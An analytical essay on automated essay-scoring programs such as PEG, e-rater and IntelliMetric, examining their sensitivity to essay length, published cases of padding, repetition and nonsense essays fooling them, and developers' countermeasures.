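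If two readers' scores correlate at .60 and essay length correlates at .62 with their total, length would correlate at about .55 with either reader's own score, because one reader is less consistent than two. A word counter would then match a reader's scores nearly as well as a second reader does, although it could not distinguish an essay from any other text of the same length.

Perelman also argues that readers agree with each other largely because of length. He says testing companies wanted consistent scores and got them after the Second World War by using the same prompt for every student, a scoring guide and very short time limits. On the same assumed figures, a shared response to length would account for about .30 of the .60 correlation between readers. The other half would come from other qualities they found in the essays.

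In *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (2007), Ben-Simon and Bennett suggested that scoring programs may in principle be less prone than people to fatigue, halo effects and the influence of handwriting and length. This is plainly true of fatigue and handwriting, but less clear for length, since a program fitted to readers' scores also picks up their preferences.

### The 2012 comparison of scoring programs

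In 2012 Mark Shermis, dean of education at the University of Akron, and the data scientist Ben Hamner reported on the Hewlett Foundation competition, in which nine companies' programs had scored essays from six states. The eight sets of writing contained 22,029 responses, and the researchers kept back 4,343 of them for the final test. Shermis and Hamner concluded that the programs could produce scores similar to those of human readers. In its press release, the university announced "virtually identical levels of accuracy."

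Perelman presented a rebuttal to a convention of writing teachers the next year, Inside Higher Ed reported. His main objection, set out in full in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (Perelman, 2024), was that the study tested human readers and programs differently. It compared the two readers with each other but compared the programs with an official score, which the states had calculated in different ways. In some sets, the official score was the sum of the two readers' scores. In four sets, it was the higher of the two, so a program could gain by rounding up.

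The table gives the correlations from his critique. A sum of two readers' scores is easier to match than a single reader's score, so where the official score was a sum, the last column estimates the median program's correlation with a single reader. The estimate is the program's correlation with the sum multiplied by √((1 + r)/2), where r is the correlation between the two readers.

| Set | Official score | Two readers | Median program and official score | Median program and one reader (estimate) |
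|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum of two | .73 | .80 | .74 |
| 2, ideas and style | One reader's | .80 | .71 | .71 |
| 2, grammar and spelling | One reader's | .76 | .67 | .67 |
| 3 | Higher of two | .77 | .72 | – |
| 4 | Higher of two | .85 | .76 | – |
| 5 | Higher of two | .75 | .81 | – |
| 6 | Higher of two | .74 | .77 | – |
| 7 | Sum of two | .72 | .78 | .72 |
| 8 | Mostly sum of two | .61 | .70 | .63 |

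In sets 1, 7 and 8, the programs' apparent lead over the readers nearly disappears, and the median program does about as well as a second reader. The readers were clearly better in set 2, where programs and readers had the same target, and in sets 3 and 4, where the programs had an easier target. The programs did better in sets 5 and 6, perhaps because of the rule about the higher score. "Virtually identical" is therefore too strong, although in some sets the typical program did about as well as the readers.

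Perelman's comparison has its own problem, because the programs in set 1 had nearly twice as many scores to choose from as the readers did. The readers used a scale of 1 to 6, while the official score ran from 2 to 12. Perelman emphasizes that the readers agreed exactly on 64 percent of the essays, while the median program matched the official score on only 44 percent.

Shermis disputed the importance of the higher-score rule in a 2014 reply, according to Perelman (2017) in *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, a report on a proposal to use scoring programs for Australia's national school tests. The peer-reviewed version of the study, also from 2014, was more cautious and ended with a long list of limitations. One was that the researchers' agreement with the companies barred them from running statistical tests comparing the programs with the readers. Seven of the nine companies later let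 the researchers release their scores. Bennett and Zhang (2016) reviewed the results in *Validity and Automated Scoring* and, according to Perelman, found the human readers more reliable. Bennett had no obvious reason to favor the readers, since he held a senior research post at ETS, which had entered a program in the competition.

In a 2014 article, Perelman found that the programs' scores correlated more strongly with word count than the readers' scores did. This would happen even if the programs had weighted length exactly as the readers did, so it doesn't show that they overvalued length. When a regression formula includes length, its scores correlate with length at r/R, where r is the correlation between length and the readers' scores and R is the multiple correlation. Because R is less than 1, r/R is always larger than r. In the first PEG trial, it was .32/.71, or .45. The formula gave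 length no more weight than the teachers did, but its scores had none of the teachers' inconsistency, so length explained a larger share of the variation in them. The average of a large panel of readers would show a similar increase. A program overvalues length only if its scores correlate with length more strongly than r/R.

The link between length and score also depends on the kind of writing. The states had scored four of the eight sets on how well students understood a text, not on how well they wrote. The prompt for one of these asked what obstacles builders faced in trying to let airships dock at the Empire State Building, and the scoring notes listed eight. A student who named six would write more than one who named two, and would deserve the higher score.

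Fleckenstein and colleagues cite better evidence that programs overvalue length, from a study of National Assessment of Educational Progress essays. In that study, standard versions of e-rater, with weights set by statistical fitting, gave length even more weight than human raters did.

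## The evidence that Project Essay Grade itself could be tricked

*An Overview of Automated Scoring of Essays* (Dikli, 2006) presents the case against the early PEG as settled. It says writers could "trick" the program by writing longer essays because it relied on indirect measures of writing skill. Dikli does not describe an essay, a student or a score. For evidence, she cites a 2000 article by Karen Kukich, who directed research on language processing at ETS.

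Kukich's article was one of several in *The debate on automated essay grading* (Hearst, 2000). It gave an insider's history of the field and described how ETS was using computer programs to supplement its human readers. Kukich had co-written papers about e-rater, ETS's rival to PEG. Her account of PEG's weaknesses could still be accurate, but it also helped to make the case for e-rater.

The claim that PEG could be tricked appears to be an inference from its formula, which gave length a positive weight. The inference is reasonable. Based on the published weights, adding one standard deviation of filler would have moved a median essay to roughly the 67th percentile, but nobody seems to have published a test of this. A researcher could easily have run one by copying the punched cards for an essay and feeding both sets through the computer together as one essay.

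Dikli offers the trick as an example of poor scoring accuracy, but a program can score ordinary essays accurately and still be easy to fool with unusual ones. In the first trial, PEG agreed with individual teachers almost as well as the teachers agreed with each other.

She also cites Rudner and Gagne among those who criticized scoring programs as vulnerable to cheating. Their two examples are hypothetical, and neither involves length. They suggest that a well-written essay about baking a cake could get a high score from PEG on a question about the causes of the American Civil War. They use the word "tricked" only for the Intelligent Essay Assessor, which might conceivably reward a string of relevant words with no sentence structure.

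### The early critics

ETS had published criticism of PEG long before it had a competing product. In *Look Upon Ayodha*, Davis (1965) criticized three papers that the Connecticut group had presented at a symposium that year. Page explained the reasons for the project, Arthur Daigon discussed the grading of English compositions, and Herbert Garber compared the computer with human judges. Davis's ten-page memorandum discussed these papers but did not test the program, and it appeared two years before Page published the full list of weights.

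A later review, Chung and O'Neil's *Methodological Approaches to Online Scoring of Essays* (1997), was much more favorable than its reputation suggests. It treated PEG and latent semantic analysis, the method behind the Intelligent Essay Assessor, as first attempts at a new problem. Chung and O'Neil were "impressed by their current performance" and called the direction of the field extraordinarily promising. Dikli cites them for the complaint that PEG attended to the surface of an essay and ignored its meaning, but she also credits them with observing that PEG could track students' writing errors.

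The complaint about meaning is correct for the first formula but less fair to the research as a whole. In a later experiment in junior and senior high school classes in four subjects, Page's group looked for appropriate subject vocabulary and its synonyms as well as features of style. Together, the two kinds of measure predicted teachers' grades better than either did alone. Checking vocabulary would probably have caught the cake essay, but not a paragraph about the Civil War that appeared twice.

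### Page's answers to his critics

By 2003 Page had heard the objections for nearly forty years. In his chapter for Shermis and Burstein's book, he classed them as humanist, defensive or construct objections.

The humanist objection is that a computer cannot understand or appreciate an essay, so it cannot measure what a human reader measures. Page replied with a version of Alan Turing's test, in which an examiner passes written questions under two doors and tries to tell which one has a computer behind it. Page imagined seven doors, with human readers behind six and PEG behind the seventh. The examiner passes essays under all the doors and gets back only scores. Page wrote that with the 300 Praxis essays, the computer is easy to identify because its scores agree best with those of the other judges.

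This is a clever answer, but Page's game is easier for the computer than Turing's. Turing's examiner could ask whatever seemed most likely to expose the machine, whereas the Praxis essays came from prospective teachers who wanted to pass. An examiner with that freedom could submit a good essay with its sentences shuffled. Human graders would mark it down, but at least the first version of PEG would have given it almost the same score as the original.

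Page conceded the most to the defensive objection, which concerns playful or hostile students. He acknowledged that the Praxis research covered only "good-faith" essays by motivated writers, and that real use would require some defense against bad-faith ones. PEG already checked for common vulgarities, which often appear in bad-faith essays. Page thought its many other measurements could similarly flag bizarre essays for a person to inspect. Testing programs with human readers already set aside essays that are unreadable or off topic. Page admitted that nobody had shown PEG could catch bad-faith essays comprehensively, and called doing so a welcome research challenge.

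A search for vulgarities would not detect padding that contains none. A flag for unusual length would catch some padded essays, but also many of the best ones.

Page added that the question was moot for most uses, because high-stakes tests generally had at least one person read each essay as well. A human reader is a real safeguard against nonsense but a weaker one against moderate padding. On the business school admission test, for example, Dikli describes a rule that combined e-rater's score with one reader's and called in a second reader only if the two differed by more than a point. Padding that gained a student less than a point could easily have gone unnoticed.

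Page exempted classroom and other routine uses from the safeguard, and these later became a large part of PEG's work. Measurement Incorporated reported in 2017 that the program had scored more than six million practice essays in the previous year. The company also describes PEG as "the scoring method" for 344,000 responses on Utah's state writing test between 2009 and 2014.

The construct objection is that PEG counts the wrong things, however well its scores correlate with those of human readers. Page answered by asking how anyone knows that a human judge is qualified. Testing companies stop inviting judges whose scores correlate poorly with those of the other judges, and by that standard PEG would rank as the best judge.

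He was right that critics often held the computer to a stricter standard than people. But agreement with other readers works as a standard for people partly because a company can assume that they have read the essays. A judge who secretly scored by word count might also be asked back, since on the SAT essay those scores would match a reader's nearly as well as a second reader's do. Correlations on ordinary essays don't show how such a judge would score a padded one.

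### Could students be coached to beat it?

When Page was promoting the revived PEG in 1995, some educators asked whether teachers would start coaching students to write long essays rather than good ones. Bereiter told Viadero about a similar problem in the early days of the SAT. Researchers had found that questions on such things as contemporary world knowledge predicted success in college better than anything else, but they never used the questions because colleges didn't like the suggestion that students could prepare by reading newspapers instead of studying.

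Page and his colleagues replied that teachers would not know which indirect variables the program measured, because the researchers did not plan to disclose them. This could not have kept length secret, because Page had published all thirty original features in 1967, and his 1994 paper included the fourth root of the word count. Viadero's article itself gave length as an example of what the program could detect.

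When asked what advice a test-preparation company might offer, Page suggested "stay on the subject" and "address the issue", but the 1967 formula did not measure whether an essay did either.

In 2003 he made a better argument that did not depend on secrecy. A typical PEG model had 30 to 40 variables, so it would be hard to coach a writer on all of them at once. A writer who did master them all would quite likely be a good writer anyway.

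A writer didn't have to master all of PEG's features to raise a score. The score was a weighted sum, so a gain on one feature counted in full whatever happened to the others. Page's argument would be stronger if the weight had been spread evenly. In a formula with thirty unrelated and equally important features, raising one by a standard deviation raises the machine's score by 1/√30, or about .18, of a standard deviation, enough to move a median essay to about the 57th percentile. In the real formula, length had about two and a half times that effect.

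Length is also easier to change than most of the other features. With the 1967 weights, a student would have to reduce spelling errors by about 2.5 standard deviations, or increase commas by about 3.6, to gain as much as from adding one standard deviation of length. Any student with time left can add another paragraph, but learning to spell takes years, and a student who already makes few errors has little room to improve.

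A student could have exploited much of the formula by following two tips from a tutor, to write more and to use some long words. If following them raised essay length, average word length and the spread of word length by one standard deviation each, and the other 27 of the thirty variables stayed the same, the predicted score would rise by .32 + .12 + .30 = .74. The machine's scores had a standard deviation of .71, so this is a gain of about 1.04 standard deviations, enough to move a median essay to about the 85th percentile.

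The second half of Page's argument also has a gap, because a text can be bad and still have the measurements that good writers' essays may tend to have. The shuffled essay has nearly all of them, and so does a polished essay that a student has memorized and reproduced on the wrong topic.

PEG's present owner has since changed how the scores add up, which brings the scoring much closer to what Page's argument required. Bunch and colleagues explain that the models released in August 2017 for its classroom sites limit how much each aspect of writing can add to the score, so a student who wants to keep raising it has to improve several aspects rather than just one.

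### Rabid aardvarks and Queen America

At least one student set out to fool PEG. In the 1990s, 122 students at Windham High School in eastern Connecticut tried the program. According to Viadero, one of them, Nicolas Wright, who was a freshman at Colby College by 1995, wrote a grammatically correct but absurd essay arguing that an outdoor recreation club would be too dangerous for children because of rabid aardvarks, along with sharks and tsunamis in the swimming pools. He said it got a high score and that any human grader would have recognized it as gibberish.

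This is closer to direct evidence than anything Dikli cites, but it has little to do with length. It is also Wright's own account, and Viadero does not give the score or say how a teacher marked the essay, although teachers at the school also graded the students' work. Wright's word "gibberish" may be too harsh. By his description, the essay argued logically from silly premises, and a teacher with a sense of humor might have given it a decent grade for writing. The researchers answered that few students would risk failing a real test for a joke. Page still recommended that, for the time being, at least one person look at every essay the computer graded.

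In 1999, Mark Shermis and colleagues discussed an invented example of a fluent but factually wrong essay. It described Columbus's voyage with the names scrambled, so that a "Queen America" sailed into Santa Maria. A program that ignored facts might well give it a high score. They answered that anyone able to invent such a passage could also write a correct essay, and so would have little reason to submit a false one.

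This argument is persuasive for deliberate parody but less so for honest mistakes. The joke works only if the writer knows who and what the names refer to, and Wright could presumably have written a sensible essay about the recreation club. In an online list of questions and answers about PEG, Measurement Incorporated discussed what it called the "Columbus Problem", giving the example of a statement that Columbus had steered his little fleet to the coast of Santa Maria. The statement is grammatical and on topic, but the Santa Maria was one of the ships. A student who wrote it in good faith would not know enough to correct it. The company said that scoring programs of the time could not catch such errors without a store of knowledge about the specific question.

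The answer that the writer might just as well have written a good essay also fails when the writer is a computer program. Perelman and his students built one, the BABEL Generator, that produces grammatical nonsense. According to Curmudgucation's *Grading Good-faith Gibberish* (2016), a post on an education blog, the historian Diane Ravitch used it to generate an essay that PEG Writing, the classroom version of Project Essay Grade, scored 4 out of 6. One passage began "Myrmidon at absurd lies in the search for reality". This is a single essay, reported secondhand, and PEG Writing is a distant descendant of the 1967 formula. The essay's rare words may have helped its score more than its length did.

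Measurement Incorporated acknowledged that PEG "can be fooled", in a statement quoted in an email from Perelman that appears in a 2015 post by Ravitch. The company explained that PEG presumed good-faith essays, and that attempts to spoof it with gibberish, repetitive phrases or off-topic prose would produce "essentially meaningless results". Because it mentions repetitive phrases, this is the nearest thing to an official admission about padding, though it is unclear from the statement whether repetition would raise or lower a score.

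Perelman thought the company had nearly admitted that students were already using BABEL, or something like it, to game the program, but the passage he quoted doesn't mention any such students. The company may have written it because teachers asked, or because critics like Perelman had been testing scoring programs themselves.

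## Attempts to fool later scoring programs with repeated or meaningless text

Before ETS used its e-rater program on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, challenged people to write essays that the program would score wrongly. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of PEG. Karen Kukich, one of the five researchers, wrote the article that Dikli cited for the claim that writers could trick PEG.

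### ETS's challenge to writers

Twenty-seven people took part, including linguistics professors, students, and ETS specialists in writing assessment. The researchers told them how e-rater worked, including which cue words it looked for. Each writer received two GRE prompts and was asked to write two essays on each, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low, and to explain why. The writers submitted 63 of the 108 essays requested, according to a summary of the study in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014).

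Two trained readers also scored every essay from 1 to 6. They knew the general purpose of the study but not what each writer was trying to do.

| | Two readers | E-rater and one reader |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 52% | 34% |
| Same score or one point apart | 92% | 65% |
| Correlation | .82 | .42 with the first reader, .37 with the second |

E-rater does far better on ordinary essays. In another study that Wendler and Bridgeman include, a later version's scores on one of the two GRE tasks correlated at .79 with a reader's, while two readers' scores correlated at .74 with each other. A developer who tested the program only on ordinary essays would not have noticed the problem.

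The writers were much better at raising scores than at lowering them. Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, e-rater scored 26 above the readers' average. Of the 24 meant to score too low, it scored only 10 below that average. The writers made no prediction for the other nine. These counts include half-point differences, which usually mean that e-rater matched one reader and differed from the other by a point. If only differences of a point or more are counted, the writers succeeded with 20 of the 30 and 6 of the 24.

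Some of the high scores may not have required trickery, because e-rater tended to give scores near the middle of the scale and so would have overrated many bad essays. But that can't explain essays that got a 6 from e-rater and very low scores from human readers. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, describes some that repeated whole paragraphs and others that used key phrases from the question but merely agreed with the statement they were supposed to analyze.

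Repetition produced the largest gaps between e-rater and the readers. Some writers copied the same set of paragraphs several times. Others disguised the copying by rewording the first sentence, replacing a few key words and reordering the remaining sentences. The e-rater of that time relied partly on counts of grammatical structures and cue words, and copying a paragraph increases such counts without any new writing. (ETS later added flags that send essays with this kind of repetition to human readers.)

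Most attempts to get a low score for a good essay failed, probably because good essays tend to have the features e-rater measured, whether or not their writers want them there. The attempts that worked used subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions. Writing a short essay might have worked better. Mark Shermis once ran the Gettysburg Address through several early scoring programs, and its 271 words earned only 2s and 3s. The speech doesn't answer an exam question, though, so its length may not have been the only problem.

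The study doesn't report what score e-rater would have given the repetitive essays if each paragraph had appeared only once, so there is no way to tell how much the copying added to their scores.

### More words

FairTest's *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)*, an undated page from a group critical of standardized testing, describes how a family in Virginia tested a scoring program that ETS had developed for schools. Zachary VanDerwerker had to describe his school for people who had never seen it. He instead typed "I just wanted to see if this computer program worked" eight times in a paragraph and submitted eight copies of that paragraph, 640 words in all. The program gave him a 4, its highest score. ETS's criteria for a 4 included specific details and some variety in sentence structure.

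His mother, Mickey, who campaigned to change Virginia's tests, then submitted the opening paragraphs of Stephen King's "Hearts in Atlantis" as an answer to a question about what makes a good friend. They scored 3. When she pasted the same paragraphs in twice, they scored 4.

Zachary's mother's essay is a better test of length than his. Nobody knows what a single copy of his paragraph would have scored, and his error-free sentence may also have helped. Her King extract received scores at two lengths, and both versions had the same vocabulary, rate of errors and irrelevance to the question. The extra point must therefore have come from the added length or from something that increases with it, such as the number of paragraphs.

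Even one case like this is informative, because a human grader might give the second version a higher score by chance, while a program scores consistently. The case shows that doubling a text could raise its score on this program, but not how often or by how much. The program reported only whole numbers up to 4, so the underlying score might have barely crossed a cutoff or risen well past it. The story also reached an advocacy group's website because the trick worked, and families whose doubled essays got the same score as before had nothing to report.

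Jones ran a more systematic test, described in *ACCUPLACER's Essay-Scoring Technology*. He helped direct the writing program at Seton Hall University, where incoming students took a placement test called WritePlacer Plus. A program called IntelliMetric scored their essays on a scale of 2 to 12. Jones and a colleague suspected that it overvalued length, so he altered real students' essays and resubmitted them.

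| Change to the essay | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Joined two essays | 6 and 6 | 9 |
| Joined two essays that took opposite sides | 7 and 7 | 10 |
| Joined two essays on different topics | 7 and 7 | 9 |
| Padded an essay from 176 words to 276 | 6 | 8 |
| Corrected the mechanical and grammatical errors in an essay | 6 | 8 |

The essay that was half about technology and half about taking a second job also got a 9 for focus. But the padded essay is closest to what a student might do. Jones added sentences such as "Lots of changes have happened ever since our country first started" to an essay that had just made the same point. This raised the score as much as changing 65 words to correct the errors in a different, badly spelled essay. The filler used short, plain words, so a richer vocabulary can't explain the gain.

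The instructions asked for 300 to 600 words. The original was far too short and the padded version was nearly long enough, so a human reader might also have raised the score a little. Jones doesn't report how people scored the altered essays, but a reader seems very unlikely to give a 10 to an essay that argues for a second job and then against it.

He also found that length accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the program's scores on 221 unaltered essays (a correlation of about .92). That alone doesn't prove the program gave length too much credit, because he didn't calculate the same figure for human readers of those essays. The altered essays are better evidence. In a set of 208 that he examined himself, no essay longer than 373 words scored below 8, the passing mark at many colleges. He advised high school seniors to write at least 400 words.

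### Fancier words

PEG Writing once gave 4 out of 6 to an essay produced by Perelman's BABEL Generator. Perelman built the generator in 2014 with two undergraduates from MIT and one from Harvard, meeting once a week for four weeks (Perelman, 2020, *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*). They started from ETS's published description of e-rater. According to it, long and uncommon words raised the vocabulary score, and the program used the number and length of an essay's parts as proxies for organization and development.

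A user types in one to three keywords, and the generator produces about 500 words of nonsense. Judging by the samples Perelman prints, it reuses many sentence patterns with different words filled in, and it keeps returning to the keyword or a synonym for it. In one pattern, people will always do something to the topic, "some for" one thing and others for another. The vocabulary is grand and nearly random, as in "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

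The group tried the essays on e-rater, LightSide, a classroom version of IntelliMetric, and EASE, from the online course provider edX. Perelman says all four gave high scores, but the article has figures only for e-rater. He got them by paying to use an ETS practice site for the GRE, which accepted essays of up to 1,000 words. To get closer to the limit, he generated two essays from the same keywords and alternated their paragraphs. He submitted 38 essays, all of which scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 of them scored 6.

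Fourteen of those sixteen were between 950 and 999 words long. Perelman takes this as a sign that length matters, but it is persuasive only if most of the lower-scoring essays were shorter, and he doesn't give their lengths. ETS researchers later ran BABEL essays through a newer version of e-rater, which gave them 3s and 4s on what appear to be the same two GRE tasks. Perelman expects that essays twice as long would have scored higher, and he may well be right, but the difference from the earlier scores could also come from the change of version.

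It's also unclear how much the fancy words contributed to the scores, because the essays were long and mostly grammatical too. A 2014 ETS study replaced words in essays with longer, rarer ones and found only a modest gain. Perelman objects that the researchers replaced just 5 percent of the words, or ten in a 200-word essay. His own essays used far more such words, but he would have needed plain versions of the same length to measure the effect of the fancy words.

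### The right words in a senseless order

The third trick does not change an essay's length. *Taking a Spin on the Intelligent Essay Assessor* describes three trials that McGee, who ran a college writing program, conducted in 2001 on the software's public demonstration page. The company behind the software claimed that it understood meaning and measured factual knowledge without relying on "superficial factors such as word counts." McGee took one of the higher-scoring sample essays on each of three topics and made it worse.

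The first essay explained how blood moves through the heart. McGee put its thirteen sentences in reverse order, and the score stayed at 4 out of 5. The second was about the Great Depression and the New Deal. He reversed its facts, so that Roosevelt became a radical who set out to "diminish opportunity in business", and the essay still scored 5 out of 5.

For the third trial, McGee scrambled many of the words in a diagnosis of a stroke patient and replaced others. In the new version, the writer promises to "fasten his angular gyrus to his occipital lobe." This time the content score fell from 7 to 6 on a ten-point scale, but the mechanics score rose from 6 to 7 and the overall score remained 7. McGee reports that four years later all three altered essays still got the same scores.

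The first result follows from the program's use of latent semantic analysis, which represents an essay by the words it contains and ignores their order. The method therefore represented the reversed essay and the original identically. McGee acknowledges that someone who understood the method better might have predicted this, though the company's advertising would not have led anyone to expect it.

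A listserv message on FairTest's page says that McGee typed an essay "backwards" with hardly any effect on the score. "Backwards" overstates the change, because the words within each sentence stayed in their normal order.

IntelliMetric was no better at detecting sentences out of order. Jones put an essay's 21 sentences in random order, and its score stayed at 8. The first PEG formula would have behaved in much the same way. E-rater had similar trouble with factual accuracy in 2012, when the New York Times had Perelman test it. TIME reported that it could be fooled easily and gave its highest score to his absurd essay about greedy teaching assistants.

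None of these changes raised the overall score, so a student has no reason to scramble a sensible essay. But they do show why padding is hard for such programs to penalize. A reader notices when a paragraph is repeated or the argument changes sides, while a program that measures only which words an essay contains, or how many, has no comparable way to detect this.

### Do the developers' replies hold up?

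McGee heard Mary Fowles, one of the researchers behind the e-rater challenge, explain at a 2001 conference how ETS had used such tricks to improve the program. ETS representatives argued that the only fair test of a scoring program uses essays like those students really submit, which Fowles and others at ETS called "good faith efforts." Their argument is reasonable for estimating how accurate a program is today, but less reassuring about what will happen once students learn what the program rewards.

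There are signs that some test-takers have already learned to game automated scoring. On GRE essays from mainland China, e-rater's scores were more than half a standard deviation higher than human readers' scores. Perelman quotes ETS researchers who suggested that coaching schools might be the reason, because they had students memorize long passages to reproduce in the exam. Another ETS study pointed to other possible causes, including that e-rater penalized language errors too lightly and tended to overvalue long essays. Memorizing a passage is hard to classify as good or bad faith, because the student is trying hard to do well but the passage is weak evidence of how well the student can write.

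Another reply is that fooling a program takes skill. According to NCTE, PEG's researchers admitted in 2001 that a good writer could fool it with a nonsensical essay. KQED's *More States Opting to Robo Grade Student Essays by Computer* reports a more recent version of this argument from Nitin Madnani, a senior research scientist at ETS. Perelman had said that students would quickly learn to use big words, complex sentences and stock phrases such as "in conclusion". Madnani answered that if someone is smart enough to pay attention to everything the program measures, this isn't exactly a hack.

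He has a point about some of the tricks. Many students couldn't write a page of BABEL's prose by hand, with its rare words and elaborate syntax, and as Perelman himself says, they can't bring the generator into an exam. Learning a list of unusual words is at least a kind of studying, although BABEL's scores suggest that students wouldn't have to learn what the words mean.

The reply doesn't hold for copying, which takes little skill. Most people who took up ETS's challenge may have been unusually good writers, and all of them had a description of the program, but the trick that worked best was repeating a paragraph. Zachary VanDerwerker needed only one ten-word sentence. Jones's padding took a little more effort, but anyone who can restate a sentence can do it. Students do have to know that the trick works, and a student who is wrong about that risks handing in a ridiculous essay. Ordinary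 padding is less risky because it looks like a normal but wordy essay.

The last reply is that a person also reads the essay when the result matters. Powers and colleagues support this, warning that e-rater may fail as "the sole method of scoring in high-stakes assessments." The protection a reader gives depends on how the testing company combines the two scores. Of the 30 essays written to score too high in the ETS study, e-rater scored eight at least two points above the readers' average. Nearly all of those would have gone to a second reader under the business school test's one-point rule. Another twelve were 1 to 1½ points too high, and many of those could have been missed by the rule.

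Wendler and Bridgeman describe a much safer rule for the GRE, in which e-rater's score serves only as a check on the human reader's. If the two disagree, another person reads the essay. The final score comes entirely from people, so a student gains nothing by fooling the program. But Perelman quotes a page from ETS's website, as it stood in 2020, according to which the final score is the average of the two scores when they closely agree. Padding an essay would then raise the final score by half of whatever it added to e-rater's score, as long as the gain was too small to bring in a second human reader.

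Less important tests may have no human reader at all. ETS distinguishes between the GRE, where e-rater works alongside people, and Criterion, its writing service for schools and colleges, which gives students immediate automated feedback. Students who cheat a practice tool mostly waste their own time. Cheating matters more in college placement, where the score decides which course a student takes. WritePlacer Plus appealed to colleges partly because they didn't have to hire anyone to score the essays. At a college with a cutoff of 8, the student whose essay rose from 6 to 8 with a hundred words of filler would have gained a place in regular first-year English, whether or not they were ready for it.

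## What developers changed to resist padding, and how well it worked

An obvious precaution against padding is to leave essay length out of the formula, as ETS did when it built e-rater. In *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* (1999), Burstein and Chodorow explained that the developers excluded direct measures of length because the readers' scoring guides did not list length as a criterion, even though it predicted the readers' scores well.

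Length still affected scores indirectly, because the program fed raw counts of grammatical structures and cue words into its regression, and longer essays usually have more of both. Two of the five features that appeared most often in its formulas were the number of words such as "would" and "might" and the number of phrases such as "for example".

Extra text could also raise the content score. E-rater divided an essay into separate arguments, scored each from its vocabulary, and combined the results:

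content score = (sum of argument scores + number of arguments) / (number of arguments + 1)

Unlike an ordinary average, this formula gives a higher score to an essay with more arguments of the same quality. If every argument scores 5, an essay with two arguments gets a 4 and an essay with five gets a 5. Copied paragraphs would have worked as well as new arguments, because they have the same vocabulary as the originals. This may help explain why repeating paragraphs worked so well in ETS's 2001 challenge.

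In *Beyond Essay Length*, Chodorow and Burstein (2004) measured how much better e-rater predicted readers' scores than a word count alone, using essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). The 1999 version explained little of the variation in scores beyond what length predicted. The 2001 version did significantly better because it relied more on topical content and on the complexity and diversity of vocabulary. This improved the scoring of ordinary essays, but a program that measures much more than length can still reward padding.

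### Organization and development

Version 2 of e-rater replaced dozens of features with ten. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, reported taking great care to make them relatively independent of essay length. Longer essays tend to contain more errors, for example, so the program divided the number of errors by the number of words. Many essays had no errors of a given type, which made the statistics awkward, so it first added one to every count:

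error rate = (errors + 1) / words

Adding one to the error count makes the error rate depend partly on length. An error-free essay gets a rate of 1/300 at 300 words and 1/600 at 600, so the longer essay appears to have half the error rate. Filler also dilutes real errors. A 300-word essay with five errors has a rate of 2 percent, and adding 150 words of correct but empty prose would lower it to 1.3 percent.

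The organization feature is based on "discourse elements", stretches of text that the program labels as an introduction, thesis, main point, supporting idea or conclusion. The program compares the essay with a model that has eight elements: an introduction, three main points, each with a supporting idea, and a conclusion. Missing elements lower the score, but a fourth main point doesn't raise it. The development feature is based on the average length of the elements.

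If every word belongs to an element, the number of elements times their average length equals the number of words in the essay. The table shows how different kinds of padding would affect these two features, assuming that the program labels filler and copied text as ordinary writing.

| Essay | Elements that count | Average words per element | Total words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete essay | 8 | 40 | 320 |
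| The same essay copied out twice | 8 | 40 | 640 |
| The same essay with 20 words of filler in each element | 8 | 60 | 480 |
| Unfinished essay with one main point | 4 | 40 | 160 |
| Unfinished essay plus two paragraphs of filler | 8 | 40 | 320 |

Copying out a complete essay gains nothing on either feature, which is a clear improvement on the first PEG formula. But filler spread through an essay raises its development score, and filler paragraphs can stand in for the missing parts of an unfinished one. Attali and Burstein print a sample essay with one sentence labeled "irrelevant", so the program might have discounted filler, but they don't say that it did.

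These features generally had the largest weights in the formula. On the argument task of the business school admission test, organization alone had 23 percent of the weight. Across all the tests, the two features that compared an essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the topic had an average combined weight of 15 percent.

According to Perelman, ETS researchers Attali and Powers later found that organization and development were so closely related to the number of words that they could replace both with a word count. Their study, *A Developmental Writing Scale* (2008), followed writing performance from fourth grade to twelfth. The wide age range may have strengthened the relationship, since older students usually write more. Even so, the substitution suggests that the two measures added little information to a word count.

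The averages that Attali and Burstein report for development lie between 3 and 4, which is too low for a number of words, so they are probably logarithms. Adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. If organization was on a similar scale, a formula that added the two features would come close to including the logarithm of essay length.

Changing the weights was a simpler remedy. *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays* (Attali, 2007) compared weights fitted to readers' scores with equal weights for every feature. The equal-weight scores were just as reliable and correlated significantly less with essay length. Much of e-rater's dependence on length therefore came from fitting it closely to human readers, and ETS could reduce that dependence without making scores less consistent. Equal weights could not eliminate the dependence, because two length-related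 features out of ten would still have a fifth of the weight.

The problem persisted. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) examined groups of GRE test-takers whose average e-rater scores differed notably from their average human scores. According to Barkaoui and Woodworth's summary, e-rater overvalued organization and development compared with human readers and sometimes undervalued content. Walsh and Ivan (2026) still put text length first among the irrelevant features that affect scoring programs of any design.

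### Filters for repeated and off-topic text

A filter checks essays for signs of a particular trick and takes suspicious ones out of automated scoring, often by sending them to a person. It doesn't change the scoring formula. According to Perelman, ETS has used flags with e-rater for text copied from the question, off-topic essays, essays that are too short or too long, structures that the program can't analyze, and excessive repetition of words, phrases or sentences.

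An exact copy of a paragraph is easy to detect, but it is harder to say when a student has used the same word too often. In *Toward Evaluation of Writing Style*, Burstein and Wolska had two expert graders read 296 essays and mark words whose repetition harmed the essay. Each grader found the problem in about a quarter of the essays, but both found it in only 40. Their kappa (agreement beyond chance) was only .5. Within those 40 essays it was .88, so the graders could agree on which words were overused once they agreed that there was a problem.

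Some of the disagreements are easy to understand. For example, one grader objected to the word "shorts" and the other did not, but the essay was about whether students should be allowed to wear shorts, so the writer had to name them somehow.

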